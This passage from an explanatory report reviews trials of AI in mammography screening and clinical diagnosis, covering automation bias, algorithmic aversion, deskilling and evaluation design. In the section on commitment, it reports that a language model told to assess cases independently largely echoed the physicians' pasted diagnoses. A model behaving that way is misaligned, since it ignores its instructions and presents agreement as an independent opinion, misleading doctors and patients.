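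MASAI largely avoided this problem. Its panels handled 2,023 cases with AI and 1,958 without. A second radiologist read cases with a score of 10, but those cases went to a panel only if a radiologist also had doubts. Lehnen and colleagues used what the manufacturer says is the same algorithm, but cases could go straight to a panel because of a score of 10, and the panels' caseload rose by 61%. The way each programme used the software's output can explain that difference, but the software's accuracy can't.

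### Whether the results will carry over

Other programmes have not yet repeated MASAI's main result. Hernström and colleagues knew of no other randomised trial of AI in mammography screening when they published in 2025, although several were in preparation or just starting. Lehnen and colleagues still described MASAI as the only such trial in February 2026. The trials in preparation use different reading procedures, so they will test the general idea more than MASAI's specific procedure.

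Less rigorous studies from other countries mostly find that AI can maintain or increase detection while reducing reading, but their results on recalls differ. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, reports that recalls fell by about 20% in a Danish programme and an American practice but rose by 13% in a Spanish programme. It suggests that the threshold and the handling of disagreements explain the direction of the change better than the algorithm does. A hospital that buys the software used in MASAI should therefore not expect the same results unless it also copies MASAI's procedure.

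Radiologists at other centres may behave differently from those in the MASAI trial. All the mammograms in MASAI were read at one centre, which used one make of X-ray machine and had mostly experienced staff, and only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. The centre recalled about 2% of women, far below the usual American rate. Radiologists who are used to recalling more women might raise many more false alarms when the AI gives a high score.

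The software will also change. The MASAI team plans to keep the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run newer versions on them. Those runs will show whether the scores improve, but not how radiologists would have responded to the new scores.

### Deaths and overdiagnosis

Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of MASAI's three main analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have harmed the woman. She may then have unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy, and nobody can tell afterwards that she didn't need it.

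In MASAI, adding the interval cancers to those found at screening gives about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Random assignment should have put nearly equal numbers of women with cancer in each group, and chance alone probably doesn't explain a difference of 65. AI must have helped to find some of the extra cancers before they would have appeared at a later screening, and others may be overdiagnosed.

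This also affects how to read the trial's sensitivity, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Sensitivity here is the share of cancers found at screening, out of all those found at screening or in the interval that followed, so finding a harmless cancer raises it as much as finding a dangerous one.

The types of cancer found provide some clues. A large rise in low-grade cancers in situ would be most worrying, since these have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. In MASAI, 53 of the 76 extra cancers found at screening were invasive, and both groups had just three low-grade cancers in situ of the milk ducts. PRAIM is less reassuring because, after correction, AI was associated with one extra cancer per 1,000 women, of which about 0.6 was cancer in situ.

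Later screening rounds should help to distinguish early detection from overdiagnosis. If AI mainly found cancers sooner, fewer should turn up in the AI group in the next round, and the total numbers of cancers in the two groups should move closer together. If the difference in totals persists for years, overdiagnosis becomes the more likely explanation.

It will be even harder to establish whether AI-supported screening saves lives. Most women whose cancer is found at screening live for many years, and the researchers chose MASAI's size to compare interval cancers, which are much more common than early deaths. Even with long follow-up, the trial may be too small to show a difference in deaths.

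## Consulting a language model on a diagnosis

A mammogram program receives the same image as the radiologist, but a doctor who consults a language model has to describe the patient and choose what to include. If she types that a baby has a fever and a stuffy nose but leaves out his fast heart rate, the model will probably suggest a cold, as she would. Both then make the same mistake for the same reason, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the diagnosis is right.

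The model answers with several possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, and tests to order next. The doctor can check this reasoning against the patient's record, which is hard to do with a score alone, but a fluent argument for the wrong disease may also persuade her. Such answers are hard to mark as right or wrong, so researchers usually ask physicians to grade them with a scoring guide. Many of the percentages in these trials are therefore shares of the available points, not of patients diagnosed correctly.

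Researchers have tried several procedures for consulting a model:

| Procedure | What happens |
|---|---|
| Free consultation | The doctor asks the model whatever she likes, whenever she likes. |
| Commitment first | The doctor writes down her own diagnosis before she reads the model's. |
| Synthesis | The doctor and the model each assess the case, and the model then lists where they agree and disagree. |
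| Interruption | The model checks the doctor's notes in the background, and an alert appears only if it detects a likely error. |
| Approval | The model questions the patient and drafts a diagnosis and plan, which a doctor edits, approves or rejects. |

### Free access to GPT-4

The best-known trial in which physicians could consult a language model freely is now dated, because it tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in late 2023. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American physicians to work with or without GPT-4. Both groups could also use ordinary resources such as Google. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they named three possible diagnoses, gave the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps.

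Physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92% when the researchers entered the cases themselves. A physician who had obtained and copied those answers would have outscored most of her colleagues. The size of GPT-4's lead is uncertain because its score came from only three runs through the six cases. The researchers estimated its lead over physicians without AI at 16 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 30.

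Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians may not have known how to prompt the model, whereas the researchers had refined their own prompt over several attempts. The physicians may also have received good advice and ignored it. Or the test may have favoured the model, because clinicians had already picked out and summarised the facts of each case.

### Prompts and tidy cases

Poor prompting can't be a general barrier, because physicians did benefit from free access to GPT-4 in another trial that began at about the same time. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 physicians made decisions about five patients' care, such as which tests and treatments to order, as new information arrived. Those with GPT-4, who had received only basic training in using it, scored 43.0%, compared with 35.7% for those without it and 43.7% for the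 model alone.

The scoring probably made the benefit look larger than it was. Graders gave credit for correct answers but did not deduct points for wrong ones, which favors longer answers. Adjusting for answer length cut the advantage from 6.5 points to 3.7, though the remaining difference is still unlikely to be due to chance. Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case.

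In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) wrote detailed instructions for GPT-4 in advance, so 70 physicians only had to paste in each case. They used the same cases and scoring as the 2024 trial. Physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own opinion first scored 82% after revising it. Physicians without AI scored 75%, and the model alone scored about 90%.

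The trial is good evidence that a ready-made prompt and a set procedure can help, but it can't separate their effects from those of experience with generative AI. It had no comparison group using the ordinary chat version, and 39% of its physicians already used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% in the 2024 trial. The 75% comes from the first answers of the group that later revised them, so some of that group's rise to 82% may come from looking at the case twice. This problem doesn't affect the 85% score, which came from a separate group of physicians.

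In an October 2026 review, Sánchez concluded that AI had not improved open-ended diagnostic reasoning, but based this on the 2024 trial alone. The review also cites a trial in which wrong advice still misled physicians trained in using AI, so better prompting won't solve every problem.

Nobody has measured how GPT-4 would score on these cases with a typical physician's prompt, so it is unclear how much of the 92% was due to the researchers' skill at prompting.

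Newer evidence weakens the explanation that tidy cases favoured the model. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2026), published in Science, used the records of 76 real emergency patients. The medical news service epocrates reported that OpenAI's o1 model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis at the first assessment in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for physicians. The researchers supplied the information in stages, as it had become available in the hospital, and the model's lead was smaller at later stages, according to R&D World. Although the records were real, hospital staff had still asked the questions and written down the answers.

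### Whose opinion comes first

If a doctor records her diagnosis before reading the model's, the hospital can see when the model changed her mind and whether it should have. Everett and colleagues found that physicians who revised their answers improved their score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%.

Physicians who saw the model's opinion first did no worse overall, and they scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. This doesn't show that seeing it first is safer, because the model was nearly always worth following on these six cases, and anything that made physicians follow it more closely would have raised their scores. If the model had been wrong more often, the same influence might have lowered them.

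Commitment also had an unexpected weakness because the physician's answer influenced the model. Physicians pasted in their own diagnoses along with the case. The model had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them, but the researchers suspected from the transcripts that it wasn't doing so. They compared 58 of the model's answers with physicians' first answers to the same cases. The model's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had already received her answer, and in 3% when it had not.

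A doctor in this position may mistake a reply that mostly repeats her own opinion for a second opinion. The remedy is to withhold her diagnosis from the model instead of telling the model to disregard it. Software could send the case to the model and hide the reply until she has committed to a diagnosis.

The synthesis, which came after both opinions, was a table of the candidate diagnoses that showed whether the physician, the model or both had proposed each one, with a short critique. This could save a busy doctor from searching a long answer for the point that matters. But the model is summarising its own disagreement with the physician, and it follows no fixed rule for weighing the two opinions, unlike the scoring system that Zöller and colleagues used to merge lists of diagnoses. The synthesis was also missing from 10% of the cases in which physicians had answered first, according to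 the trial's preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025). Both groups had access to a synthesis, so the trial can't show how much it helped.

### Alerts in Kenyan clinics

A doctor who chooses when to consult a model has to realise that she needs help. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, found this to be a problem with its first AI tool, introduced in 2024. Clinicians had to click a button to get feedback, and did so in only about 60% of visits. Most of these clinicians were clinical officers, who see patients on their own after three years of study and a one-year internship.

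*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes its replacement, AI Consult. Each time a clinician finishes a section of the patient's notes, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks what she has written so far. A green tick means it found no problem. A yellow bell offers advice that she can open or ignore. She must acknowledge a red warning before continuing, but she can leave her decision unchanged.

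Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high, and she heard a sound through her stethoscope that suggested a heart defect. A specialist confirmed the defect. Njeri said she would have sent him home without the alert. She might not have thought to ask a chatbot about a cold, but the alert depended on someone entering his heart rate.

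Penda had to work out when to interrupt clinicians. It first considered checking the notes when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also gave so many red warnings about missing patient history that Penda made the threshold for them more lenient.

To test the system, Penda gave it to about half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits, and independent physicians graded the notes from 5,666 of them without knowing who had used AI. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. About 29% of their visits had a diagnostic error, compared with about 35% for clinicians without it.

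Those results call for caution because OpenAI paid for the study, selected the graders and took part in the analysis. The graders also often disagreed with one another, and they judged the notes, not the patients. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so part of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

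In a later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) measured patient outcomes directly. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

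Michigan Public reported this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that wasn't statistically significant. Before the adjustment, the AI group had slightly more failures, which readers could easily miss. Adjusting was sensible because the mix of clinics differed, with one clinic supplying 23% of the AI group's patients and only 9% of the comparison group's. Still, a benefit that appears only after adjustment and may be due to chance isn't reliable. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because treatment so rarely fails in primary care.

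### When clinicians ignore good advice

The Kenyan trial also gives the best evidence that clinicians discount correct advice, as may have happened in the 2024 trial. Agweyu and colleagues asked experts to review 1,000 red alerts. The experts rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 72% of cases.

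Clinicians can learn to use such advice better. In the first month of the earlier study, clinicians with AI Consult left nearly as many red warnings unresolved as the group without it would have. Penda then sent colleagues to coach them and showed each clinician how she compared with her peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20%, compared with the roughly 40% there would have been in the group without AI. Diagnostic errors were 6% lower with AI Consult in the first month and 16% lower after the coaching began. The later trial added no incentives to follow the advice, which may be one reason for its weaker result.

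Ranking clinicians by unresolved warnings gives a worse score to those who correctly reject bad advice. Penda would do better to count only the warnings that a reviewer finds the clinician should have followed.

A green tick is also easy to misread as approval. Korom and colleagues found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended with a red rating for the diagnosis, 35% of those that ended with yellow, and 21% of those that ended with green. Interrupting clinicians less often makes them more likely to take each warning seriously, but it also leaves more errors unmentioned. Clinicians who expect to be warned of errors may check less carefully when no warning appears.

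### Approving a drafted plan

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) takes over more of the work. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) tests a version that asks the patient questions by text but must not offer a diagnosis or advice. It then drafts a summary, a list of diagnoses, a plan and a message to the patient. A physician reads the conversation and the drafts, edits the drafts, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

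Actors played patients in 60 invented cases. Early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same task as AMIE under the same restrictions. AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the physicians and 63.3% for the other group. The study probably underestimates the clinicians, who had no training in this unusual way of working.

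Reviewing AMIE's work took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. However, the reviewers' changes improved the quality of the diagnosis in only 4 of the 60 cases, lowered it in 13 and made no difference in 43. This resembles the earlier example of a veto that adds more errors than it removes because the machine is already accurate.

Reviewers still reliably corrected details that AMIE had got wrong, and many of their edits served other purposes, such as shortening a long note. The reviewers and the experts who graded their edits may also have disagreed about what makes a good note. But the task was tiring, and some reviewers wanted an easier way to contact the patient. A physician who only reads the conversation depends on the questions AMIE asked. AMIE covered 64% of the warning symptoms listed for each case, more than either group of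 clinicians, though a good doctor wouldn't necessarily ask about all of them.

AMIE has since talked to real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 people who chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment in Boston. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses. A supervising physician watched each chat live and could stop it. None needed to, though one corrected AMIE when it described a past operation as upcoming.

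AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. Experts who didn't know the source rated its diagnoses about as highly as the physicians', but found the physicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The physicians had met the patients and had been sent AMIE's list, so their judgments were not independent of AMIE's. About half of the final diagnoses had no test to confirm them, and AMIE's suggestions may have influenced some of those. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients were better off.

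In 16 of 60 surveys, the physician said she had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment. In Boston this did little harm, because the physician still saw the patient. If the physician's approval were the only safeguard, a busy physician might approve a plan without reading it.

### Fitting the procedure to the time available

Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent 10 to 12 minutes on each written case. In the Kenyan trial, a whole consultation, including the time with the patient, typically took 11 minutes. A clinician who sees five or six people an hour can't discuss each of them at length with a model, so alerts suit her better. Commitment and synthesis suit a puzzling hospital case, where an extra ten minutes is a short delay compared with days of the wrong treatment.

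Saving time can be a benefit in itself. RheumNow's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model certified in the European Union for medical use. The model didn't make diagnoses of rheumatic disease more accurate, but it reduced the time needed per case.

Developers have replaced most of the models in these trials, and Agweyu and colleagues say their results describe one point in the development of a fast-changing technology. Ignoring a model's advice does more harm when the model is more accurate.

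A hospital could combine several of these procedures. The model would assess the record without access to the doctor's opinion, the doctor would enter her own diagnosis, and an alert would appear only if the two differed and the difference changed what to do next. She would keep her independent judgement and lose little time on routine cases. None of these trials tested that combination, and it would still miss cases where the doctor and the model make the same mistake.

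## Keeping the human's judgement independent and skilled

A radiologist adds nothing to a program's reading if she copies its answer. In the earlier example, she missed 25% of cancers and the program missed 20%, but with independent errors both missed only 5%. Suppose she sees the program's answer first and accepts it half the time without checking. Together they miss 0.20 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 12.5% of cancers. If she always accepts it, they miss 20%, the same as the program alone. Copying also makes the two agree more often, so the arrangement looks more reliable even though it misses more cancers.

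### Planting wrong advice

Copying an AI's answer is hard to detect in ordinary work, because people who judge independently also agree with the AI when both are right. Researchers therefore plant wrong advice and count how often people follow it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, counted an answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. A match doesn't prove copying, since the resident might have made the same mistake unaided. If people give a particular wrong answer 15% of the time on their own and 40% of the time after seeing it suggested, the advice raises the rate by 25 percentage points.

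The best-known experiment, from 2023, lacks that baseline. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale with help from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first 10 were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

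| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Diagnostic Imaging noted that the radiologists never graded the mammograms without suggestions, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have got wrong anyway. Sánchez adds that systems in clinical use make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can sway even very experienced radiologists, but it does not show how often this happens in a clinic.

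Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which did include unaided readings. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked. Inexperienced readers called the wrongly marked scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. With so few readers, the greater protection could be due to chance, but specialists may also find it easier to recognise a harmless variation in a blood vessel than to choose between adjacent BI-RADS grades.

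### When the program marks nothing

An AI tool can also mislead a reader by leaving a cancer unmarked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 study that used a commercial AI tool and its real errors. Ten readers interpreted 60 cases without AI, then again with it six weeks later. On the 14 cancers the tool had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

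Eye tracking showed that readers looked at those images slightly less intently with AI, making 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47. This small change seems unlikely to explain the large fall in sensitivity. The readers may have seen many of these cancers but been reassured because the AI hadn't marked them.

The tool's false marks did less harm. On healthy women's images that the tool had wrongly marked, readers' specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. In one case, the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six of ten to two, although the tool had marked three places. All three marks scored 35 or lower out of 100, which may have reassured the readers. A hospital that tested its staff only with false marks would have missed the more dangerous effect.

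Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, also found that AI made radiologists less likely to flag an image. They used mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had cancer. Three radiologists shared the double reading, first without AI and six weeks later with its scores and marks. The table also shows what the hospital's radiologists had decided at the original screening.

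| | Original screening | Study, without AI | Study, with AI | AI alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Women flagged | 34% | 59% | 46% | 36% |
| Sensitivity | 64% | 84% | 78% | 69% |
| Specificity | 96% | 67% | 85% | 96% |

With AI, all three figures moved closer to the AI's. Individual readers changed 168 readings from suspicious to normal and only 6 the other way, which is too lopsided to be explained by ordinary inconsistency. After discussing the flagged cases, the radiologists using AI missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed without it.

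The AI clearly influenced the radiologists, but it is less clear that the influence was bad. Nobody had told the radiologists how common cancer was in the sample. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed and began flagging more readily, and that the AI, which was set for ordinary screening, then led them to flag less. As a result, they missed 23 more cancers and recalled 71 fewer healthy women, or about three for each cancer. Few people would accept that trade-off. But if sensitivity and specificity shifted by the same amounts in ordinary screening, where about 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, roughly 500 healthy women would avoid a recall for each additional cancer missed. Someone who considers a miss 49 times as bad as a false alarm would welcome that.

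### Doubting the machine

People sometimes check a machine's opinion more carefully than a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave four radiologists in Strasbourg the mammograms of 220 women, with boxes that either an AI program or another radiologist had drawn around suspicious areas. The researchers decided at random whether to tell the second reader who or what had drawn the boxes.

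When the second readers knew that the AI had done the first reading, they corrected an error in 19.1% of readings, compared with 13.6% when they didn't know. After adjusting for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reading had come from the AI, mainly because the second readers removed the AI's false alarms.

They had reason to be suspicious, because the researchers had told them how accurate the program was, and its specificity was 71.5%, compared with 84.5% for the human first readers. Their extra care didn't make up for this difference. When the AI went first, 80.8% of final decisions were correct, compared with 85.0% when a radiologist did. In another experiment, which Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.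 Naming the source may therefore help only when people also know its weaknesses.

The Strasbourg readers also rejected 13 correct flags from the AI but none from a human. In six of the 13 cases they didn't know the flag's source, so prejudice against AI can't be the whole explanation. Most of the tumours were small or faint, and the readers may have learned from the program's many false alarms to dismiss flags on such areas.

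*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, calls the tendency to reject a program's information "algorithmic aversion". This tendency may come from experience, as a senior radiologist who advised on *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* said that many colleagues had had bad experiences with older detection software. The Kenyan clinicians who did not heed valid warnings and the London arbitrators who overruled correct flags show that this error also matters outside the laboratory.

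A remedy for copying can worsen the opposite error, rejecting good advice. Suppose a doctor and a program disagree on 100 cases, and the program is right on 70 of them and the doctor on the other 30. She follows its advice 60% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong, so her final decision is right in 42 + 18 = 60 cases. A stern warning about AI then lowers both rates by 20 points, to 40% and 20%. She now follows good advice in 28 cases and rejects bad advice in 24, for a total of 52 correct decisions. If the program had been right on only 30 of the 100 cases, the same warning would have raised her total from 60 to 68.

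Experiments that plant a lot of wrong advice therefore favour any remedy that makes people more suspicious.

### Training, warnings and displayed confidence

Teaching doctors about AI doesn't fully protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions with serious errors in three cases. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, NEJM Clinician reported, and those exposed to the errors reasoned significantly less well. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm without eliminating it.

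Similarly, a general warning that an AI system is unreliable does not help a doctor find the particular answer that is wrong. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

Dratsch suggested to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that software should show the probability of each output. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) later tested a related idea in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomly assigned 72 physicians trained in AI to see ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases either alone or with two additions. The additions were ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, which was averaged from the ratings of three other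 language models and shown with a traffic-light colour. Three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. Physicians who saw the additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9) than those who saw the recommendations alone.

This is better evidence than most remedies have, but the benefit in practice may be smaller. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so there were unusually many errors for the ratings to flag. The other models may also detect errors planted by researchers more easily than ChatGPT's own, because language models tend to make the same errors. Since the physicians saw both additions together, the trial can't separate their effects.

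### Explanations

Experts disagree about whether software should explain its answers to keep people from copying them. In *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) regard explanations as a key way to help radiologists understand a program's reasoning and work with it confidently. Sánchez objects that many explanations are approximations that another method computes after the program has answered. Small changes to the image can alter the explanations, and two methods can explain the same answer in contradictory ways.

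The evidence favours Sánchez's caution. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

Greater confidence doesn't show that an explanation has worked. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents looked at mammograms again after seeing the AI's output. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement, so they had become surer without finding anything new in the image.

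A program's explanations are probably most useful when the doctor can check them against something other than the program. The alert about the Kenyan baby's heart rate led the clinical officer to listen to his heart, which gave her new evidence. A coloured patch on an X-ray shows a doctor where to look, but not whether the shadow there is a tumour.

### Judging first, pausing and planted tests

A doctor who records her judgement before seeing the machine's can't copy the machine's in that first answer, although she may still defer to it afterwards. But delaying good advice can make it less helpful. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites research in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors received them before forming hypotheses, and helped little afterwards. This is consistent with the trial by Everett and colleagues, in which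 physicians who saw the model's opinion first made better final decisions, although the model's advice in that trial was nearly always worth following.

The trial also suggests that writing down an answer first does not stop people from changing it. Of the 43 physicians who answered first, 14 asked the model no further questions, but all 14 changed at least one answer after reading its opinion. A hospital might reasonably have doctors answer first when the software is new or often wrong, and relax the rule if the hospital's records show that the advice is nearly always right.

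A forced pause before a doctor can accept advice is easy to build into software, but it only gives her more time to think. Ten more seconds may be enough to notice that a program hasn't accounted for a patient's age, but they won't help her consider a disease she has never heard of. Sánchez points out that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as biased thinking does, and that training aimed only at bias has had inconsistent results.

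Hospitals could also adapt the researchers' method by mixing old mammograms with known outcomes into the everyday queue. Some would carry wrong AI output, to test whether radiologists follow it. Others would show hard-to-spot cancers with correct AI flags, to test whether radiologists dismiss them. Hospitals would remove the test cases before anyone contacted a patient. Radiologists would have to know that the queue includes test cases, but not which ones they are.

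Such tests would take a long time to show clearly how often one person follows wrong advice. If a radiologist follows it on 15 of 50 planted cases, her true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 44%. The tests could also change the behaviour they measure. Fifty planted cancers among 10,000 mammograms would nearly double the number of cancers she sees, and radiologists in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues flagged far more women when cancer was common. Pooling results across a department would require fewer tests per person.

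### Losing skill in colonoscopy

People who resist copying an AI's answers may still lose the ability to judge alone if they rarely have to. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen in real time. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, it raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

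In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced it. In the three months before, 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they used AI for some patients but not others, and found adenomas in 145 of the 648 they examined without it (22.4%). The fall was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower, HMP Global Learning Network reported.

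A before-and-after comparison like this can't prove that AI makes doctors worse, although many people took it as proof. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers didn't record, or something else may have changed at the centres between autumn and winter. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

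HealthDay reported a result that strengthens that doubt, which is that the endoscopists found adenomas in only 25% of the patients they examined with AI. If AI had helped them as much as it helped doctors in the trials, they should have found more than the earlier 28%. Perhaps fewer of the later patients had adenomas, so part of the fall was unrelated to skill. Or the AI may have helped very little, or the endoscopists may have become less careful in every examination.

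### What later studies found

A larger Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of patients in whom the endoscopists found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

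| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced endoscopists did about as well after AI as before it. The experienced ones changed little throughout.

The two studies may both be right, because they measured different things. The Polish endoscopists were switching between assisted and unassisted examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, it would resemble a lapse in attention more than a lost skill. It would still matter to patients, because hospitals that adopt AI usually intend to keep it, and the system will sometimes be unavailable.

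The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss of skill either. AI didn't improve the experienced endoscopists' results, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill. The inexperienced ones had about 17 months between the first and last phases to improve with practice, so their lack of improvement could mean that AI slowed their learning. Some of them also did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

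Other studies are more encouraging but have similar limits. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises a three-year study of 53 endoscopists. Those who had found the most adenomas at the start kept improving in examinations without AI, and the rest showed no significant change. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI later did better on their own than those who had learned without it, but the study compared only six endoscopists. Together, these studies suggest that a large, lasting loss of colonoscopy skill is unlikely over a few years. They can't rule out a smaller loss, or one that appears only in doctors who have never worked without AI.

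### Keeping in practice

The evidence from driving shows that drivers look away while a Level 2 system is on, but not that they drive worse when it is off. If Bainbridge is right that manual skill fades without use, they eventually will. Researchers could test this with the Norwegian design, by measuring how people drive before they get such a system, while they own it and after they give it up. Losing skill would matter most at Level 3, where a driver out of practice may have to take over in conditions that the car can't handle.

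Drivers can keep in practice by switching the automation off on some trips, but they then lose whatever safety it provides. Doctors can keep in practice by doing some colonoscopies without AI, but if AI helps as much as it did in the randomised trial, every 100 of these examinations would leave about 14 more people with an undetected adenoma, though mostly a small one.

If radiologists commit to a reading of each mammogram before they see the AI's marks, they can practise their skills while the patient still gets the benefit of the software. Keeping those skills in use would be a good reason to have radiologists read first, even if doing so turned out to do little against automation bias.

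## Testing whether the arrangement works

Even independent, skilled people may make worse decisions with a machine than the machine would make alone. To test whether the arrangement works, a hospital or carmaker has to choose whether to compare the pair with the person alone, the machine alone, or the better of the two. The pair can outperform one of these but not another.

### The same results, different verdicts

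*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people did different tasks with advice from equally accurate AI.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

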